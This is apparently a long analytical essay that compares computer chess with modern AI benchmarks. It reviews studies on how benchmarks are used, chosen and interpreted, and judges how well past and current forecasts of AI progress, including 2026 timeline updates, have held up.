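G = [n / (n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The coefficient is 0 if a community uses every dataset equally and 1 if it uses only one. If one dataset has 70 uses and three others have 10 each, the coefficient is 0.60, which was the median for all communities in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each community, Koch and colleagues found a rise of 0.113 over the period. In the four-dataset example, a rise of that size would take the leading dataset from about 62 of the 100 uses to 70. The rise was smaller in language research.

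Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use. Researchers also relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks. Only about 7 percent of papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose.

This is much better evidence of steering than anyone has for chess. But the coefficient measures which data researchers used, and two teams can try very different methods on the same photographs. Koch and colleagues also consider some concentration on the same datasets healthy, because researchers need a shared test to compare results.

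### The case for shared tests

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts most of the complaints against benchmarks but still defends them, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians would have kept the test data private, but machine-learning researchers put it online and competed on it for years, which should have produced programs that were good at one particular set of photographs and little else.

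Researchers later checked whether this had happened. More than 15,000 papers had used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in just ten categories, including frogs, trucks and ships. Well-known models ranked in largely the same order on it as on ImageNet, and their ImageNet order held up on many other datasets. One team built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main networks of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the networks ranked in the same order, though accuracy figures did not carry over between datasets.

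This is strong evidence that the contest identified methods that were better at recognizing images in general. It does not show what the neglected methods might have achieved with the same effort. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should value ideas over small gains in score, also cites studies in which the winner depended on the choice of test set or on random variation in training. Both sets of findings can be true if rankings are stable for models whose scores differ widely but unstable for top models whose scores are close.

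Hardt thinks language models have weakened his own argument. These models learn from much of the internet, and nobody outside the company that built a model knows how much it has trained on questions like those in the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Many benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can change the order of the top ones. Both problems were smaller in chess, because everyone could study the same openings and programs competed at only one game.

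### What the scores measure

Few people disputed that an Elo rating measures how well a program plays chess, but there was argument about what chess showed about thinking. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) see the same leap from a specific test to a general ability in how people use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks. They compare both to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to contain everything in the world and has one room just for carrots. A finite set of photographs or sentences can't represent vision or language as a whole. DARPA's earlier contests measured performance on specific jobs such as transcribing speech, so a good score had a clear meaning.

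Raji and colleagues also repeat a complaint from the researcher Kiri Wagstaff about two popular datasets, one for classifying irises and one for classifying mushrooms. Many researchers had chased the best scores, she said, with no apparent effect on the study of irises or mushrooms. Her complaint is close to McCarthy's remark about breeding fruit flies for racing. But Raji and colleagues argue from a few well-chosen cases and don't measure how common the problem is.

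For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78 percent defined what they meant to test, but nearly half of those definitions covered ideas on which researchers disagree, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10 percent of the papers used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so many reported differences may be no more reliable than those from the twenty-game chess matches of the 1980s.

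Good questions can mislead when reused in a new setting. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what their labels say. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank models in much the same order, and a test of something else should rank them differently. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that didn't give usable rankings. Among the rest, knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as closely as tests within either group agreed with each other. In a sample of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted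 agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In a BBQ question, a model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new model.

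They acknowledge a limitation of their method. If some general ability raises a model's scores on everything, tests of knowledge and reasoning could agree even if each measures its own subject well. But a general ability can't explain the effect of the scoring format.

### Choosing the test and the score

AI companies now announce new models on their own websites and decide which results to highlight, whereas chess programmers couldn't choose which game counted. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues 231 benchmarks that 11 companies and laboratories highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63 percent were used by only one developer each, and 39 percent appeared in a single release. A few were widely used, including the coding test LiveCodeBench and the mathematics test AIME.

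This is compatible with the crowding that Koch and colleagues found, because a field can have a few dominant tests and many others that hardly anyone uses. The studies also differ in scope, as one covered research papers up to 2020 and the other covered company announcements in 2025. The change matters for steering because a company that can pick its tests afterwards has less reason to work on any particular one. It can also hide weak results more easily than a chess team that finished last could.

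Developers can sometimes choose their best score as well. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the votes are turned into ratings much as Elo's system does with game results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a typical random error of 10 rating points, the top scorer would be rated about 20 points too high.

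The same study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. In an experiment, even limited additional data from the site raised scores on a related test by up to 112 percent in relative terms. Chess competitors could also prepare for particular opponents, as Kasparov and IBM both did, but a team could not enter 27 machines and withdraw the 26 that did worse.

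### Questions that people find easy

Most benchmarks get harder as models improve, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers included an original only if at least one of five leading models had failed it at least once in four tries and at least three out of four people had answered it correctly.

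Eighteen models then tried every question six times. The best five were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. A stricter score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 percent on that score.

For a question that a model got right c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn at random are all correct is:

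C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct tries. A question scores 1 with six correct tries, 1/3 with five and 1/15 with four. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so one wrong answer in 24 tries lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

Any test that requires 16 right answers will produce a lower score than one that requires a single right answer. If a model had an independent 3 percent chance of error on each try, it would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. If it always failed the same 3 percent of questions, scattered at random among the families, the score would be about 89 percent. The actual average of 86 percent is close to the second figure, which suggests that the best models mostly fail the same few questions each time.

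People weren't perfectly reliable either. On the 136 original questions, individual people were right 91 percent of the time, and all four people answered only 86 correctly. Nobody tested one person repeatedly, so the exam can't show whether the best models are less consistent than people. But people and models tended to fail on different kinds of question. Mistakes in reading images caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Across 19 kinds of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

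Failures on easy questions matter more now than they did in chess. Deep Blue probably had similar gaps and still beat Kasparov, but people who ask a model to read charts or count stock on a shelf will run into its weaknesses without looking for them.

Kelly and colleagues want developers to use the exam to make models more reliable. They kept all but 112 of the questions private so that nobody can train a model on the rest. Like chess, the exam has a single headline score and a public ranking, but a developer who raises that score by improving how a model reads images also makes the model more useful.

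### Mathematics as a flagship

Mathematics comes closest to chess in prestige. People also agree that doing it well takes thinking, which was one of Shannon's reasons for choosing chess. But an AI system that solves an open problem produces a result people already wanted.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof also uses, and it also proves the generalized hypothesis for a larger family of functions. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Kelly and colleagues cite this result and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem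 in fluid flow to show how far models have come while still failing at simple tasks.

Mathematicians can use a proof no matter how it was produced, whereas Deep Blue's win left chess players with only six game records. Many theorems had depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if a version of the hypothesis held, a condition the proof removes.

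A proof is also harder to game than a score. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, and the result doesn't depend on the opponent, the choice of questions or the speed of the computer. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Once someone has solved a problem, others gain little by solving it slightly faster, so open problems, unlike exams such as AIME, don't reward the yearly tuning that chess tournaments did.

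Some of the old disappointment with chess could return, because a proof, like Thompson's endgame databases, can be correct without helping people understand why the answer is true. Reading 17 million lines at one line a second would take 197 days without a break. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks have also confirmed a version with 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read. Mathematicians can study the shorter version and shorten it further.

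The proof is also a poor measure of what Claude can do alone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

### What changes when the system is general

Deep Blue could only play chess, so its rating measured no other ability. A language model uses the same weights for tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Desai and colleagues found that models that rank high on one type of capability test tend to rank high on others. General-purpose models have also become much better at chess as they have improved elsewhere. The complaint that work on chess programs helped only chess programs is therefore much weaker when applied to today's benchmarks.

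The criticism of computer chess still applies to work that improves only the score. A company that picks the best-scoring of 27 versions of a model, or trains a model to suit one answer format, has gained little that is useful elsewhere. Scores alone don't show whether an improvement is useful beyond the benchmark, so outsiders need to test models on questions their developers have not seen.

Because today's models handle many tasks, benchmarks are also more likely to crowd out whole approaches than subjects. In 1980 a researcher had to choose between working on chess and working on vision, but one team can now improve a model at both. When nearly every entrant is a large neural network, readers can learn from a ranking which company built the best one, but nothing about methods that nobody has entered. Computer chess had the same problem by the late 1980s, when tournaments mostly compared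 versions of one basic design.

McCarthy blamed the pressure for quick results on chess tournaments held every one to three years. That pressure has grown since then. The 11 developers that Baack and colleagues studied averaged more than one model release a month in 2025.

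## What can forecasters learn from chess?

People who predicted when a computer would become chess champion were often also predicting how it would play and what its win would imply about intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, some early AI researchers may have been so optimistic partly because they thought solving chess might be roughly equivalent to solving AI as a whole. Anyone who believed that would have expected both to happen at the same time, but Deep Blue's win showed that they were separate events.

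This seems to suggest that forecasters should trust measured trends over judgements about what machines lack, give less weight to specialists who think a machine must use their preferred method, and avoid inferring general ability from one success. More recent forecasts give some support to each lesson, but all three have exceptions.

### Go and mathematics

Soon after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. In 2007 Hsu wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that brute force like Deep Blue's could produce a champion-level Go machine within ten years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* in 2014 that such a machine was perhaps ten years away. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

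Mathematics surprised forecasters even more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions from a 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants included experts in the subjects covered and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Both groups thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did. By December 2024, the 15 people who answered Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* were much closer.

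Forecasters have also tried to predict when AI would first succeed on a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, who estimated the chances that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help solve one. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

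| Event | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer beats a top Go player | Hut, 1997: perhaps 100 years or more | 2016 |
| | Hsu, 2007: within 10 years | 2016 |
| | Coulom, 2014: perhaps 10 years | 2016 |
| Olympiad gold standard | Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance by the actual date | July 2025 |
| | Subject experts, 2022: 8.6% chance by the actual date | July 2025 |
| | Metaculus median, December 2024: November 2025 | July 2025 |
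| Millennium-type problem | AI researchers, 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |
| | LEAP experts, 2025: 10% by 2027, 60% by 2040 | 2026 |

Most of these forecasters underestimated how fast progress would be, whereas Simon had overestimated it. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about clean energy, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

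Small differences in wording also matter. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the result. In June 2026 the median answer was December 2035. The Riemann proof settles LEAP's question, which allows human help, but it doesn't meet the Metaculus conditions because Alpöge guided the AI.

### When a trend helps

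The 2022 tournament appears to support the first lesson. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, and even the group's median forecasts did not clearly beat it. But individuals also failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, so the tournament provides little evidence about how to forecast something that is changing fast.

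Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers quantities that change faster. Its 421 participants, mostly people early in their careers who expected rapid progress, forecast what the best scores would be at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
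| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, and the worst miss, on Cybench, supports the lesson. Some people who underestimated the scores on Cybench had argued from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. SWE-bench Verified is a counterexample. OpenAI's o3 had raised the record to 71.7 percent by the end of 2024, and forecasters expected it to keep climbing quickly until it was close to the maximum, but it rose only nine points in the next year.

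FrontierMath was hard to forecast because o3 raised the record from 2 to 24 percent in one step. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that already exceeded the median pre-o3 forecast for the end of 2025. People then overcorrected. In February 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7 percent, 25 points too high. The next forecasts were too low again. Todd predicted 32 percent for the end of 2026, and AI reached 94 percent that September.

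Todd says he went wrong partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in score from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. A common way to allow for this is to extend the trend in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the share of problems solved. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The table uses the progress made in 2025 to forecast the score nine months later, starting from the record just before or just after o3.

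| Starting score | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, after o3 | 53% | 55% |

All four forecasts are too low, and they differ by up to 38 points. The advice to "extend the trend" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale and the starting date. Chess forecasters had an easier job because Elo ratings are already on a log-odds scale and have no maximum.

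Chess forecasters also knew what level a machine had to reach, because Kasparov had a rating. The usual measure of AI agents has no such target. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP's experts expected models to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough.

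A trend can also continue without producing the expected result. Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three projected when computing power would match an estimate of the brain's. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who made two of them, expected humanlike machines by about 2010, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned website. Chess programmers had measured how much extra speed improved a program's play, but Moravec had no such measurement for intelligence in general.

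### Questions with no agreed scale

Surveys about general AI are even harder to interpret. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the forecasts of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was instead when every occupation could be fully automated, the 50% date was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

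The analysis adds further uncertainty. Each researcher gave a few pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

When an outcome can't be measured, organizers sometimes have the panel judge it. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that LEAP's experts saw a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI can, for example, write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any software engineer. But the experts had estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose that scenario as the best match for what had happened. An expert who was sure progress would be moderate could still answer 23 percent, expecting some colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected the claim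 after readers pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

### Expecting the machine to work your way

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made much the same mistake about mathematics that Schaeffer and Hyatt had made about chess. In March 2025 he gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not independently write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. He conceded in August 2026 because, although no AI had quite met the terms, he expected one to do so very soon.

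In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt says he had expected models to do mathematics "in a slightly more human way". He was right that they lacked important skills, and he thinks they still lack many that mathematicians have. But some of those skills turned out to be unnecessary, and the models could make up for others with abilities no person has.

The leading method can also change before a forecast resolves. In 2024 AlphaProof came closest to Olympiad gold by searching for formal proofs in Lean. A year later Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard by writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

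Hsu is an exception to the lesson about specialists. He favoured his own method, brute force, and wrongly expected it to master Go, but his date was right. Coulom's specialty, searching with random playouts, was part of AlphaGo's design, yet his date was about eight years too late. A forecaster can be right about the method and wrong about the date, or vice versa.

Subject experts did better than superforecasters on four AI questions from the 2022 tournament, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent from superforecasters. Within LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts made very similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce. If attachment to a favourite method were the main source of error, the groups' forecasts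 should differ more.

### What one success implies

The third lesson fits Deep Blue and AlphaGo well, but it fits general-purpose models less well, because their scores on different tests tend to rise together. Someone who saw a language model win Olympiad gold in 2025 and expected such models to do better research mathematics the next year would have been right.

Even so, ability at one task doesn't guarantee ability at similar ones. Litt had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any other, but he now says this is "definitely not true". In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with unpublished solutions. The best system solved nine, but reviewers scored the writing in a third of its answers below zero on average. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but only four of its ten answers cited earlier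 work adequately.

Economic effects are a separate matter. Epoch AI's participants forecast most benchmark scores well, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Todd notes, however, that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one LEAP member compares driverless cars to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. The technology may be nearly ready, but companies have to introduce it city by city and deal with the regulations in each.

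### Failures that grew in the retelling

Critics often cite the 1950s and 1960s to argue that AI forecasts are always too optimistic. Muehlhauser checked many of the original sources and found that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1967, for example, Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But some of the most famous examples are misleading.

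In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People usually quote this without the rest of the passage, in which Simon expected people to keep an advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article had enough other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", to make his denial believable. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions still lists the quotation as one of Minsky's failed forecasts.

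In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years, or after 2022. Simon's chess forecast was still wrong, but the survey shows that his optimism wasn't typical of the field by then.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project are best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very rapid progress. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match people generally, but their median dates were later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they had moved their dates later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they moved them earlier, and Daniel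 Kokotajlo changed his median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The update defines this roughly as AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

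Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

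They then extended several trends:

- The recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028.
- Their own model, restricted to runs that match the new speed-up, gives February 2027.

These quantities are much closer to the event being forecast than Moravec's computing power was. But the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on recent data from one company, some of it self-reported. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. The event they are forecasting also depends on what a company would prefer, which is harder to observe than the result of a chess match.

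In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports a similar change at Sentinel, a forecasting group that moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That spring, LEAP's experts had given a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, and superforecasters had given 2047. The definitions differ, and LEAP's answers came before METR's estimate, but these groups clearly disagree, and none of these forecasts has been resolved yet.

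### Arguing from a single game

Chess could support either side of this disagreement. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2028 can cite the rating trend that led to Deep Blue, and someone who expects it in 2050 can cite Simon's premature forecast of a computer chess champion. People know which chess forecasts were accurate only because a computer has since beaten the world champion.

Using chess as the example also favours trend extrapolation, because the chess rating trend is famous for having continued until a machine beat the champion. By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as wrong, all too optimistic, including Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site collects the "loudest" public predictions, while Todd mostly scored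 surveys and forecasting panels, so it isn't surprising that the site found too much optimism and Todd too little.

Chess also doesn't provide a standard speed for AI progress. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to surpassing the best players, though its evidence for the 1950s is weak. AI scores on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2 to 94 percent in about two years.

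More recent cases help, but there are fewer independent cases than questions. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so a forecaster who missed that improvement would have missed all four. The tournament's results also showed no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. A good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is therefore only limited evidence that a forecaster is right about 2050.
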